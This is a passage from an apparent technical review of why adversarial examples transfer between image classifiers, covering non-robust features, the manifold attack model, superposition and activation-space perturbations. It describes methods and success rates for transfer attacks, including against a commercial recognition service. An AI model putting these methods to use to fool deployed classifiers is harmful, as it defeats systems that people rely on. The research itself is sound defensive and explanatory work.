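The lowest figures, which come from the fixed rule, are the most impressive. Under that rule, a network that learned only from the visible content would call real cats dogs and get almost everything wrong. With random labels, a network can learn partly from robust features, because each perturbation shifts them slightly towards the new label, creating a correlation across thousands of images. The fixed rule prevents this because robust features remain strongly associated with the wrong label. The 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, must therefore come from what the perturbations added.

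Eric Wallace, commenting on the paper, suggested that the new network was merely copying the one that produced the perturbations. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) agrees in a sense, since the new network learns the old one's features. But if those features were useless on real photographs, copying them would not have produced a network that classifies real photographs.

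If two models learn the same non-robust feature, a perturbation that reverses it misleads both, probably towards the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues observed this agreement on digits. To test the explanation, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that then did better on real photographs were also fooled more often by adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 when trained normally.

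Five architectures are few, but the result fits the hypothesis well. It also shows that the data are only part of the story, because all five saw the same images and still differed in how much they learned from them. The classifiers in this theory add up features with weights, so we can express the difference through gradients. If the features' gradients are perpendicular and equally long, and two models give the features weights $w$ and $u$, then

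$$\cos\theta=\frac{w\cdot u}{\|w\|\,\|u\|}.$$

Two models with weights (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) on two features have a gradient similarity of 0.96. If the weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the similarity is zero, even though both features exist in the data. The linear and quadratic models in the XOR example are close to the second case.

Non-robust features may overlap with the ones people see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same patterns as more robust ones, and uses that relationship to make targeted adversarial examples that transfer.

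### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

If all adversarial examples worked by reversing features that most models learn, it should be hard to make one that fools a single network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, did so reliably. He attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 while requiring ten other ResNet-18s, with different random starting weights, to keep giving the correct label:

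$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell(f(x'),y_t)+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\ell(f_i(x'),y),$$

where $y_t$ is the label that the attacker wants. He then tried the examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the attack. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, an ordinary attack fooled the original network 99.6% of the time and produced the chosen label on the new one 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran's attack reached 98.6% on the original and only 0.8% on the new one. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5, transfer fell from 82.5% to 1.7%.

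The data, architecture and budget were the same for both attacks, so none of them can explain why only one transferred. The attacks differed in the direction they took from the image.

Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule and changes of up to 8/255. A network trained on ordinary adversarial examples classified 23.7% of real photographs correctly. A network trained on Nakkiran's examples classified 2.5% correctly, and on 75.9% of photographs it gave the label that the rule assigns to the visible object, such as "dog" for a cat. It learned this because the perturbations contained nothing else useful.

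A second experiment used data with no non-robust features. The images were all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. But a ResNet-18 trained until it fitted nearly all 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, and it became vulnerable by overfitting to the wrong labels rather than by learning non-robust features.

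Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from features, or that the dataset alone is responsible. They add that some useful features may be learnable only by certain architectures. They think Nakkiran's result supports their view, because a new network learned nothing from the perturbations that failed to transfer. When they added his dataset to their comparison of the five architectures, it fell on the same trend line.

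This is a fair reply, though the new point on the trend line is weaker evidence than it looks. Nakkiran's attack selects perturbations that don't fool other ResNet-18s, so it's not very surprising that they don't fool another network of that kind, or that it learns little from them. The original relabelling experiment is better evidence because its perturbations helped with real photographs, even though nobody had selected them for that.

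Nakkiran has a stronger objection to the definition of a non-robust feature. He points out that for any robust feature, there is a non-robust one that differs from it only on inputs that never occur. So by the formal definition, every dataset with a useful robust feature also has non-robust ones, and only the models determine which of them matter. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition is broader than what their experiments show.

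### Moving an image out of its class

In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe that models agree on images similar to their training data and do badly on unfamiliar ones. They therefore hypothesise that an untargeted attack transfers better if it pushes the image out of its class's distribution, and that a targeted attack transfers better if it pulls the image into the target class's distribution.

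Either way, the attacker needs the gradient of $\log p_D(x|y)$, which points towards images that are more typical of class $y$. Nobody knows this density for photographs, so the researchers retrain the surrogate until its own gradient approximates it. They borrow a method from image generation, which shows that, up to a constant, the average squared distance between the two gradients equals

$$\mathbb E\big[\|\nabla_x\log p_\theta(y|x)\|_2^2+2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla_x^2\log p_\theta(y|x)\big],$$

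where $p_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to label $y$. The unknown density has dropped out. For example, suppose that a class has a single pixel with a standard Gaussian distribution, and that $\log p_\theta$ is $-cx^2/2$ plus a constant. The expression is then $c^2-2c$, which is lowest at $c=1$, where the two gradients match exactly.

The researchers added this expression to the usual training loss, retrained surrogates for 20 passes through ImageNet, and attacked them in the ordinary way. They used 5,000 images and changes of up to 16/255 per pixel. The table shows success rates for examples made on a ResNet-50.

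| Target | Untargeted, ordinary surrogate | Untargeted, retrained | Targeted, ordinary surrogate | Targeted, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 53.0% | 98.3% | 1.4% | 87.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.6% | 99.6% | 2.7% | 94.2% |
| Inception-v3 | 20.9% | 95.6% | 0.6% | 75.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 3.8% | 58.5% | – | – |

The best earlier attack in the comparison reached 18.8% on the transformer, and the best earlier targeted attack reached 46.5% on Inception-v3. On Google's commercial image-recognition service, targeted success rose from 8.2% to 48.6%. The targeted perturbations contained recognisable parts of the chosen object, such as corn on a picture of a tree frog.

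These very large gains came from changing only the surrogate; the images and the attack stayed the same. The first term of the expression shortens the surrogate's gradients, much like the input gradient regularisation that Zhang and colleagues found so effective. The second term instead makes the surrogate's confidence peak at the training images, which increases the curvature of the loss there. Retraining with the first term alone would show how much of the gain depends on the data's distribution.

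One observation does support the researchers' explanation. For the same image, perturbations from different ordinary surrogates were almost uncorrelated, whereas those from different retrained surrogates were clearly correlated. We would expect this if the retrained surrogates had all moved towards the gradient of the data.

The retrained surrogates also became less accurate, and Bayes' rule suggests why. A perfect classifier has the gradient

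$$\nabla_x\log p(y|x)=\nabla_x\log p_D(x|y)-\nabla_x\log p_D(x).$$

The surrogate responds only to what distinguishes a cat from other things, while the method requires it to respond to everything that makes an image typical of cats. These two aims conflict, so the surrogate loses some accuracy.

But leaving the distribution can't be enough for transfer. Random noise also makes an image unlike any photograph, yet Tramèr and colleagues found that decision boundaries are farther away in random directions than in the directions of other classes. Nakkiran suspected that his examples, which fool only one network, leave the surface on which natural images lie. If he is right, some ways of leaving the distribution help transfer and others prevent it. To transfer, an untargeted attack probably has to remove what makes the image typical of its class.

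### Changing the data and the models separately

Most of these experiments change several things at once, and few transfer studies vary the training data while holding the architecture fixed. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) separates these factors by classifying cases by whether the attacker and the defender share a dataset, an architecture, both or neither.

*TransferBreaker* (2026) proposes a defence for speech recognition. In its main tests, the attacker trains a surrogate on a different collection of recordings from the target's. The paper also tests a surrogate trained on the target's own data, so that only the random seed differs. Even then, the share of words the target got wrong was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than under a white-box attack. A difference in data cannot explain this gap, though the gap may be smaller for ordinary models, because the target's defence was meant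 to block transfer.

The images used to compute a perturbation seem to matter less than the surrogate model. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) studied single perturbations that work on any image, using several versions of CLIP as surrogates. Replacing ImageNet with MSCOCO, another collection of photographs, lowered the average success rate over eight classification tasks only from 69.2% to 65.4%. The choice of surrogates affected both the success rate and the perturbation's appearance more than this change did. The test didn't vary the models' own training data, so it doesn't show whether patterns in those data caused the transfer.

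In the cleanest experiment on training data so far, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) used an adversarially trained network to rebuild each CIFAR-10 training image so that it kept mainly the features that network used. Networks trained on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way were considerably resistant to attack, including those with other architectures. So changing the data alone can remove much of the vulnerability that transfer depends on.

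The opposite test keeps the data fixed. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) trained five ResNet-18s and four vision transformers on CIFAR-10. Perturbations made against one of the ResNets transferred better to the other ResNets than to the transformers. The gap between architecture families therefore appears even when every model has learned from the same images, so extra pre-training data for the transformers can't fully explain it. The data also don't explain why the transfer rate between two models trained on the same images changes when surrogate and target are swapped, or when the surrogate is given a little adversarial training.

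## Does the manifold attack model unify the explanations?

Models trained on the same images can learn different things, so an explanation based on the data must also account for what the models learn. In *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Chen and Liu (2023) propose that every classifier learns both which images belong to which class and the overall shape of the data. They call this the manifold attack model and present it as a unified framework for explaining why the inaccurate surrogates of Papernot and colleagues worked and why transfer attacks succeed less often than attacks that query the target.

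### A classifier made of two parts

In the model, natural images lie on a low-dimensional manifold $\mathcal M$, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues also assumed. In the two-class version, $A$ and $B$ are the parts of the manifold that contain the natural images of each class. The two parts are at least $2\lambda$ apart, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\lambda$, so no allowed perturbation can move an image halfway to the other class.

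Each classifier is a product of two functions, and a positive output means class $A$:

$$f(x)=f_b(x)\,\varphi(x),$$

$$f_b(x)=\frac{d(x,B_f)-d(x,A_f)}{d(x,B_f)+d(x,A_f)},\qquad \varphi(x)=\frac{r-d(x,G)}{r+d(x,G)}.$$

Here $d$ is distance, $A_f$ and $B_f$ are the regions the classifier has learned to treat as the two classes (also at least $2\lambda$ apart), and $G$ is the shape of the data as the classifier has learned it.

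The semantic classifier $f_b$ equals 1 in $A_f$ and −1 in $B_f$. If these regions are the true classes, no perturbation within the budget can fool $f_b$. The concentration multiplier $\varphi$ equals 1 on $G$, falls with distance from $G$, and turns negative beyond a distance of $r$. A negative multiplier reverses the sign of the output, and most adversarial examples in the model come from this reversal.

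Suppose the manifold is the segment from 0 to 1 on the horizontal axis of a plane, with class $A$ on [0, 0.3] and class $B$ on [0.7, 1]. The classes are 0.4 apart, so $\lambda$ is 0.2, and the budget can be 0.1. The target has learned both classes exactly. With $r=0.05$, its multiplier at height $h$ above the segment is $(0.05-h)/(0.05+h)$.

The target outputs 1 for the image at 0.02. If the attacker lifts the image to a height of 0.08, the semantic classifier still outputs 0.79, but the multiplier is −0.23, so the target's output is −0.18 and its answer changes to $B$.

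A surrogate that has the same multiplier but has learned the regions [0, 0.05] and [0.45, 1] is inaccurate, since it puts the clean images between 0.25 and 0.3 in the wrong class. At the lifted image, its semantic classifier gives 0.69 and its output is −0.16, so the same perturbation fools it too.

### When every example transfers

Theorem 4.8 turns this case into a general result. It assumes that both models have $G=\mathcal M$ and the same $r$, that $r$ is below the budget, and that the target makes no errors on clean images. Then, for every natural image $x$ inside one of the surrogate's learned regions, all of the surrogate's adversarial examples $x'$ fool the target:

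$$f_s(x)\,f_s(x')<0\;\Rightarrow\;f_t(x)\,f_t(x')<0.$$

The proof starts with a perturbation that changes the sign of the surrogate's output. The surrogate's learned regions are too far apart for the perturbation to change the sign of $f_b$, so the multiplier must have turned negative. The target has the same multiplier, and the perturbation is also too small to change the sign of the target's semantic classifier, so the target's output changes sign as well.

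The manifold attack model explains how an inaccurate surrogate can work. It also doesn't require the models to have gradients, so in principle it covers transfer between very different kinds of model, which the gradient theory cannot. The assumption that the target is perfectly accurate doesn't matter much, because the same proof works for a flawed target at any image inside its own learned regions.

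The theorem covers only some images, though. If the data are spread evenly over the two classes in the plane, 58% of the images lie in the surrogate's learned regions. The image at 0.24 lies outside them, and moving it sideways to 0.26 changes the surrogate's classification but not the target's.

The result does not depend on accuracy. If a surrogate had learned the two classes the wrong way round and misclassified every clean image, all its adversarial examples would still transfer, because Chen and Liu count any change of label as adversarial, even a change from the wrong label to the right one. Under the definition in *TRS*, which requires both models to classify the clean image correctly, this surrogate would have no successful transfers.

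### When none do

Chen and Liu also construct models whose adversarial examples never transfer. In Proposition 4.9, $G$ includes the space directly above and below each learned region, up to a height of $\varepsilon$, which rules out adversarial examples there. The surrogate's $G$ is built from its own learned regions, and the target's from the true classes. If $x$ lies in one of the surrogate's learned regions, and every point of the manifold within the budget of $x$ belongs to one of the classes, then none of the surrogate's adversarial examples at $x$ transfer.

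In the plane, take the image at 0.04 and move it along the segment to 0.12. That point is 0.07 from the surrogate's nearest learned region, so with $r=0.05$ the multiplier is −0.17 and the surrogate's answer changes. The target isn't fooled, because 0.12 is an ordinary image of class $A$. This is an on-manifold adversarial example, and it amounts to a natural image that the surrogate never learned to classify. (The definition as printed sets $r$ equal to the whole budget, which would leave the surrogate with no adversarial examples at such images. The proof uses a smaller $r$.)

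Theorem 4.8 and Proposition 4.9 both apply to the image at 0.04, but one predicts that all adversarial examples transfer and the other that none do. They differ only in the multiplier, and the theory doesn't explain which multiplier a network will learn.

Theorem 4.13 gives a condition under which the target has off-manifold adversarial examples. A smooth, compact manifold has a distance $\Delta$ within which lines leaving it at right angles do not meet. If $r$ is smaller than both $\Delta$ and the budget, every natural image has an off-manifold adversarial example, which the attacker can reach by moving at right angles to the manifold.

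Chen and Liu treat $\Delta$ as a measure of curvature, but it also depends on how close distant parts of the manifold come to each other. Suppose the manifold is folded like a paper fan, with layers 0.08 apart. If an image on an inner layer, well away from the folds, moves by at most 0.1, it stays within 0.04 of the nearest layer. With $r=0.05$ the multiplier stays positive, so the image has no off-manifold adversarial example.

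They use this to explain why transfer attacks have low success rates. But the theorem is about the target alone, and if an image has no adversarial examples, an attacker with full access would fail too. A shortage of adversarial examples on the target can't explain why the basic attack on ResNet-50 so rarely fools ViT, unless attacks made directly on ViT also fail on most images. The theorem might better explain Katzir and Elovici's observation that some source images produce more transferable examples than others, since all models would share the folds.

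### Do two models share a multiplier?

Theorem 4.8 depends on the assumption that the two models have identical multipliers, and the evidence is against it. If two accurate models had the same multiplier, every adversarial example of either would fool the other. Nakkiran's examples, which fooled one ResNet-18 but almost never another, could not exist. There would be no gap between VGG-16 and ViT, and swapping surrogate and target would have no effect. A second surrogate would not help, since one would already achieve complete transfer. The model also does not explain why a little adversarial training improves a surrogate, because gradients do not appear in any of the theorems.

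Letting $r$ differ between models would fix some of this. Suppose one model has $r=0.05$, another has $r=0.09$, and the attacker stops just after the surrogate's answer changes. An example made on the first model, at height 0.06, fools only that model, while one made on the second, at height 0.095, fools both. The first model is then an easy target and a poor surrogate, as Liu, Chen and colleagues found for GoogLeNet in 2016. Different values of $r$ would also explain why the smallest perturbations transfer poorly.

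However, this version ranks all models on a single scale by how hard they are to fool, and any example that fools one model must also fool every easier one. Attacks between convolutional networks and transformers often fail in both directions, which is inconsistent with a single ranking.

A deeper problem with the multiplier is that it depends only on the distance from $G$, not on the direction. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) calculates that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 pixel values. If the images lay exactly on a flat manifold with 216 dimensions, random noise of length $\varepsilon$, the full budget, would typically move an image $0.96\varepsilon$ away from it. Unless $r$ were above that, random noise would fool every classifier with $G=\mathcal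 M$ about as well as a deliberate attack, but in practice noise does far worse.

Chen and Liu could avoid this by choosing a different $G$. They prove that for any perfectly accurate classifier, their family contains another accurate classifier with an adversarial example close to each of the first one's. But the proof constructs $G$ by cutting out the neighbourhood of every adversarial example, so $G$ then describes one classifier's weaknesses rather than the shape of the data. The result also doesn't guarantee the converse, that each of the second classifier's adversarial examples is close to one of the first's. A classifier whose multiplier turned negative almost as soon as an image left the manifold would therefore satisfy the result too, because nearly any perturbation would fool it.

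### From the model to trained networks

The manifold attack model is motivated partly by methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which give lower scores to images unlike the training data. Lowering a score doesn't require reversing its sign. The multiplier $r/(r+d(x,G))$ also equals 1 on $G$ and falls with distance, so it fits the general definition, but it never turns negative and creates no adversarial examples. In this sense, the vulnerability comes from the chosen formula rather than the general definition.

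The final version of *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* includes an experiment, although an earlier supplement argued that an explanatory model does not need experiments. The paper drew points from two clusters on a plane in three-dimensional space, trained a two-layer network to classify them perfectly, and plotted the network's score at heights of 0, 3, 5 and 7 above the plane. The score fell with height, as a weaker form of the paper's assumption requires. But both multipliers above would pass this test. The cluster centres were also only about 5.7 apart, so most of these heights are far beyond the budgets that the theorems allow. The experiment used only one network, so it could not test transfer.

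Chen and Liu also try to extend Theorem 4.8 to ReLU networks, the standard kind made of linear pieces. If such networks stay within $\tau\le0.1$ of the ideal surrogate and target everywhere, and the budget is at most $\lambda/2$, they prove that

$$\tilde f_t(x)\,\tilde f_t(x')\le2\tau(1+\tau)^2+2\tau^2,$$

where $\tilde f_t$ is the network that stands in for the target. Transfer requires this product to be negative, and at $\tau=0.1$ the bound allows anything up to 0.26. Chen and Liu acknowledge that it does not imply transfer.

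The trouble is confined to examples near the target's boundary. In the plane the ideal target's output was −0.18, so a network within 0.1 of it would still be fooled. (The ReLU version of Proposition 4.9 is printed with the multiplier from Theorem 4.8, and would contradict this case. Its proof uses the right one.)

A bigger limitation is that these networks are built to imitate the model, and nothing shows that training would produce them. They would also be impractically large. For 784-pixel images with $r=\tau=0.1$, the size guarantee is at least $10^{1568}$ parameters.

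The earlier supplement covers the case of more than two classes, which the final version leaves out. Here a negative multiplier turns the lowest class score into the highest, so the fooled classifier outputs the class whose learned region is farthest away. But we would expect a slightly altered cat to be mistaken for a dog sooner than for a truck. Off-manifold perturbations would also allow only one wrong label per image, whereas real targeted attacks can produce many. And since the perturbation would carry no information about the new label, a network could not have learned to classify real photographs from perturbations alone, as it did in the relabelling experiment on non-robust features.

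Melamed and colleagues studied how training affects two-layer ReLU networks away from the data when the data lie on a flat subspace. The data have no component perpendicular to the subspace, so training never changes the weights in those directions, which keep their random starting values. They prove that the network therefore has a large gradient perpendicular to the subspace, and that under further conditions, moving in the same off-manifold direction can flip the label of any image.

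Both results are hard to reconcile with a shared multiplier. When the gradient points away from the data, the score rises on one side of the subspace and falls on the other, but the multiplier lowers the score on both sides. The paper does not discuss transfer, but two networks with different random seeds would have unrelated off-manifold weights. In one of its experiments, 784-pixel images lie on a 32-dimensional subspace, which leaves 752 off-manifold dimensions. Two random directions in those dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so an off-manifold perturbation made on one network would hardly affect the other.

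Two such networks would then share mostly the part of the gradient that lies along the data. Suppose this shared part has length 1 in both networks and the random off-manifold part has length 3. The gradient similarity is then 0.1. If the random part shrinks to length 1, the similarity rises to 0.5. Melamed and colleagues show that penalising large weights shrinks the random part, which may help explain why Demontis and colleagues found that strongly regularised surrogates transfer better.

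### Does leaving the manifold help or hurt?

Chen and Liu conclude that off-manifold examples play the major role in transfer. But by their definition almost every perturbed image is off-manifold, because the manifold is infinitely thin. Lifting the image at 0.26 by 0.001 makes it an off-manifold adversarial example for the surrogate, but it still doesn't fool the target. Their theorem applies only when the height is above $r$.

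In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed that decision boundaries lie close to the data manifold, so that a small step away from it changes the label. They named transferability as the main problem their model left open, but they already hoped that the common shape of the image manifold would help to solve it.

More recent work tends to take the opposite view from Chen and Liu. In *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) cite Chen and Liu's theory but argue that drifting off the manifold weakens transfer, because different models' boundaries line up near natural images and diverge elsewhere. Their method passes the image through an "anchoring" operation before computing each gradient. It also learns a better starting point, using random variants of the surrogate. Across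 16 combinations of existing attacks on a ResNet-50 surrogate, adding the method raised the average success rate on 12 targets from 22.5% to 39.3%. The table shows what each part contributed to a basic multi-step attack.

| Method | Ordinary convolutional targets | Robust convolutional targets | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic attack | 22.2% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| With anchoring | 29.2% | 12.7% | 9.7% |
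| With learned start | 30.8% | 10.1% | 8.4% |
| With both | 43.4% | 15.5% | 12.1% |

This tests the manifold idea only indirectly, because the default anchoring operation just resizes the image, which may help for the same reason as the random resizing in older attacks. Replacing the resizing with a diffusion model, which should bring images closer to natural ones, added another four to five percentage points in some cases. That is better evidence for the manifold idea, but anchoring alone helped little on transformers, where a shared manifold should help most.

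*Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) similarly hypothesises that perturbations of three-dimensional shapes transfer better if they stay in a low-dimensional subspace tied to the data manifold. In *Transcending Adversarial Perturbations*, Li, Jiang and Ma (2024) generated adversarial examples by varying the meaningful content of images and reported better transfer on handwritten digits and photographs of industrial defects. However, they did not limit the distance from the original image, so Chen and Liu's theorems, which require small perturbations, do not apply to their examples.

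Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of "manifold". *OMG-ATTACK* (Bar Tal, Haviv and Bermano, 2023) counts an image as on-manifold if a perfect classifier would recognise it as a member of some class. An imperceptibly altered photograph of a cat is still recognisable as a cat, so it is on the manifold by this definition but off it by Chen and Liu's.

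## Do similar internal representations cause transfer?

An account based on how networks store features internally includes the direction of a perturbation, which the manifold attack model leaves out. The feature-based account predicts that adversarial examples transfer between networks that arrange their features similarly.

### Three features in two dimensions

Each layer of a network turns the image into a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers often assume that a feature such as "grass" corresponds to a direction in the space of these activations. A layer with two activations has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can store three or more features in superposition, meaning that their directions overlap.

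If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ (of length 1), the activations are $h=\sum_i a_iv_i$. The network reads off feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto $v_j$:

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference, the part of the reading that comes from other features. It is usually small on ordinary images because most features are absent from any one image. An attacker can make it larger by changing several features slightly.

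This example adapts one from *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026). A network represents "cat" as (1, 0), "dog" as (0, 1) and "grass" as (−0.71, 0.71). It answers "cat" if the first coordinate is larger and "dog" if the second is. In one picture, cat has a strength of 0.6, dog 0.5 and grass 0, so the network answers "cat". If an attacker adds 0.1 of grass, the first coordinate falls to 0.53 and the second rises to 0.57. The network then answers "dog", although the amounts of cat and dog in the picture have not changed.

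A second network stores grass as (0.71, 0.71). The same change raises both of its readings by 0.07, so it still outputs "cat". A third network uses the first network's arrangement, rotated by 90 degrees. Its features overlap exactly as the first network's do, so the added grass makes it misclassify the image too.

Stevinson and colleagues prove more generally that if a rotation or reflection turns one model's feature directions and readouts into another's, the best input perturbation is the same for both. This follows almost immediately, since two such models give the same scores to every input. The proposal therefore also depends on the claim that networks trained on similar data learn similar arrangements of features.

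### Superposition and vulnerability

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) linked superposition to adversarial examples using small artificial networks, whose vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis extended this work in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (August 2025).

Their toy networks are trained to compress 100 features into 20 activations and then reconstruct the features. There are no labels, so an attack's success is measured by how much it increases the reconstruction error. Networks store more features when each one occurs rarely, so the researchers controlled superposition by varying how often features occurred. They trained 30 networks and attacked each with a single gradient step a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension, except for a dip where the networks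 stored features in opposite pairs.

Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse, whether making networks less vulnerable also reduces superposition, by training them on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. This adversarial training lowered vulnerability and superposition. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. Many robust networks also resisted attack better than their superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suggest that some arrangements of features are more vulnerable than others.

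They could test only the second direction on ResNet18, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real image network. They took ImageNet networks adversarially trained with $\ell_2$ budgets from 0 to 5 and estimated superposition using sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of features. With the same number of entries, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

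Gorton and Lewis infer that these networks have less superposition. Their evidence is indirect, because activations that vary in fewer ways would also be easier to rebuild. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. After adversarial training, networks could store more features if the task was easy and they had spare capacity, but they stored fewer if the task was hard for their size.

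Neither the toy experiments nor the ResNet18 test included an attack on a second network. They support superposition as a cause of vulnerability, but if a network were vulnerable because of an arrangement of features that no other network shares, attacks on it would not transfer.

### Does transfer follow the arrangement?

Stevinson and colleagues measured transfer in an artificial classification task. Each input contains some evidence for every class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input into a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because a formula gives the correct label, the researchers could check that a perturbation changed the network's answer without changing the correct label.

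They trained networks on three kinds of data. In the first, evidence for different classes occurred independently. In the second, evidence for classes occurred in pairs. In the third, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together. For each kind, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and compared all 45 pairs of networks. The similarity score in the table is the correlation between two networks' lists of feature overlaps. The ranges cover networks with 6, 30 and 90 classes.

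| Correlations in the data | Similarity of arrangement | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17–0.18 | 5% |
| Pairs of classes | 0.25–0.47 | 33% |
| Ring of classes | 0.80–0.92 | 98% |

Attacks hardly transferred between the networks in the 5% case, even though those networks had the same design, learned from the same kind of data and were accurate. Training on the same kind of data is therefore not enough for attacks to transfer. In this task, the data also had to contain correlations that pushed every network towards the same arrangement.

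However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the arrangement, because the researchers changed the arrangement by changing the data, which also changed the inputs they attacked. The arrangement is also hard to distinguish from the gradients in this network. The network is linear and reads each class along roughly the same direction in which it stores that class, so the overlap between two classes is roughly the weight that evidence for one has in the other's score. Networks with similar overlaps therefore have similar input gradients, and gradient similarity would probably have predicted transfer about as well. The superposition account adds a reason for the gradients to be similar.

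Removing superposition also removed the vulnerability. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When it had two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight.

### Trained image networks

The researchers then trained vision transformers and other networks on four image datasets, adding a narrow layer just before the output. Networks with different seeds developed similar patterns of overlap between classes, with correlations of at least 0.80 on every dataset. These patterns seem to follow a different rule from those in the artificial task, where features that often occurred together became more nearly perpendicular. The image networks placed similar classes, such as cat and dog, closer together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* argues more generally that the usual account of superposition,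 based on sparse and uncorrelated features, is incomplete for realistic data.

The attacks also had the side effects that interference predicts. For instance, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Some of that difference arises because, with two dimensions, all ten class scores depend on just two numbers, so the side effects can follow only a few patterns.

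These tests show that image networks develop similar interference and that attacks follow it. They did not measure transfer, so they do not show that attacks transfer better between networks whose interference is more similar.

The results also weaken the link between interference and vulnerability. Widening the layer from two to ten dimensions on CIFAR-10 cut the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12. Accuracy on clean images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under a weak attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that vulnerability is not merely a lack of capacity. But if interference in the last layer were the main cause, reducing it this much should have helped far more. Superposition in earlier layers may still be responsible.

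In one exception, the researchers started from a transformer that already had extensive pre-training. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 came close to 100%, and the order of the classes in the narrow layer varied randomly between seeds. They think that ordinary networks share an arrangement because they confuse the same classes, and this network confused almost none. Interference in the last layer should then do little to make attacks transfer between such networks. If attacks still transfer, which seems likely because the networks all start from the same pre-trained weights, something else must be causing it.

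### A rival to non-robust features, or their mechanism?

Non-robust features help predict the label, but under superposition an attack can also use patterns that don't. In the toy case, the direction for grass overlaps with those for "dog" and "cat", so an attack can use grass even though grass doesn't make a dog more likely. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on how each stores it.

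The two accounts can also be compatible. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, which would explain how Ilyas and colleagues could train a working classifier on images with the wrong labels. In the toy case, the most efficient way to turn "cat" into "dog" changes cat, dog and grass in the proportions −1, 1 and 1.41. Half of the perturbation's squared length therefore comes from reducing cat and increasing dog, which is real evidence that a new network could learn from. That half would also push the second network towards "dog", even though that network's interference is different. So some transfer is possible between networks that share features but arrange them differently.

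The artificial task doesn't show which account explains transfer. In the ring data, evidence for one class makes neighbouring classes more likely, so that evidence is both a predictive pattern and a source of interference. Transfer was highest in the condition where the two coincide.

A better test would train all the networks on the same images but impose different arrangements on them. For example, researchers could place the ten CIFAR-10 classes around a circle in a two-dimensional layer, using one order for half of the networks and another order for the rest. If interference causes transfer, attacks should transfer much better between networks with the same order. If shared predictive patterns are enough, the order should make little difference among equally accurate networks.

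### Perturbing the input or the activations

All models for a task receive the same kind of input, but each represents it in its own internal coordinates. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) that this is why perturbations of the input can transfer between models while perturbations of activations usually don't.

Their proof uses two networks that compute the same function from different activations. The first turns an input $x$ into activations $\phi(x)$ and gives the score $w\cdot\phi(x)$. The second has activations $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ for some invertible matrix $Q$, and its readout $Q^\top w$ cancels the effect of $Q^{-1}$ on the score. The two networks give the same score on every input, so every input perturbation transfers perfectly.

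Now suppose the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the activations. The first network's score changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the best choice for the first network, the ratio of the second change to the first has mean zero and variance $1/H$, where $H$ is the number of activations. With 512 activations, the effect on the second network is typically about 4% as large as the effect on the first, and it has the opposite sign half the time.

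The first and third toy networks behave this way. Adding grass to the picture fools both. The grass shifts the first network's activations by (−0.07, 0.07). Adding the same vector directly to the third network's activations raises its cat and dog readings equally, so its output is still "cat".

The proof also shows that input perturbations can transfer without similar representations. $Q$ can stretch the activations as well as rotate them, which changes the overlaps between features and can lower a similarity score, yet every adversarial example still transfers. For input perturbations, the two models' outputs need to depend on the input in a similar way, and a shared arrangement of features is one way to achieve this.

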